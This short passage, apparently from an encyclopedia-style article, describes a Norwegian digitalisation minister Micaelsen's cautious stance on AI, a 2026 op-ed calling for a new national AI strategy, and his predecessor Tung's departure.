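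Micaelsen sounded more cautious about AI. He told the press that it also had many downsides and needed clear limits. He disliked glasses with built-in AI but would not promise to ban them. Three days after Micaelsen took office, Haraldsen (2026) argued in *Norge trenger en ny KI-strategi* that the new minister's first task should be an entirely new AI strategy, and that he would also have to balance reliance on foreign companies with greater national freedom of action.

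Micaelsen predicted at the handover that this was not a final farewell to Tung. Neither he nor Støre mentioned a new job for her, and there is no record of her taking a post since.
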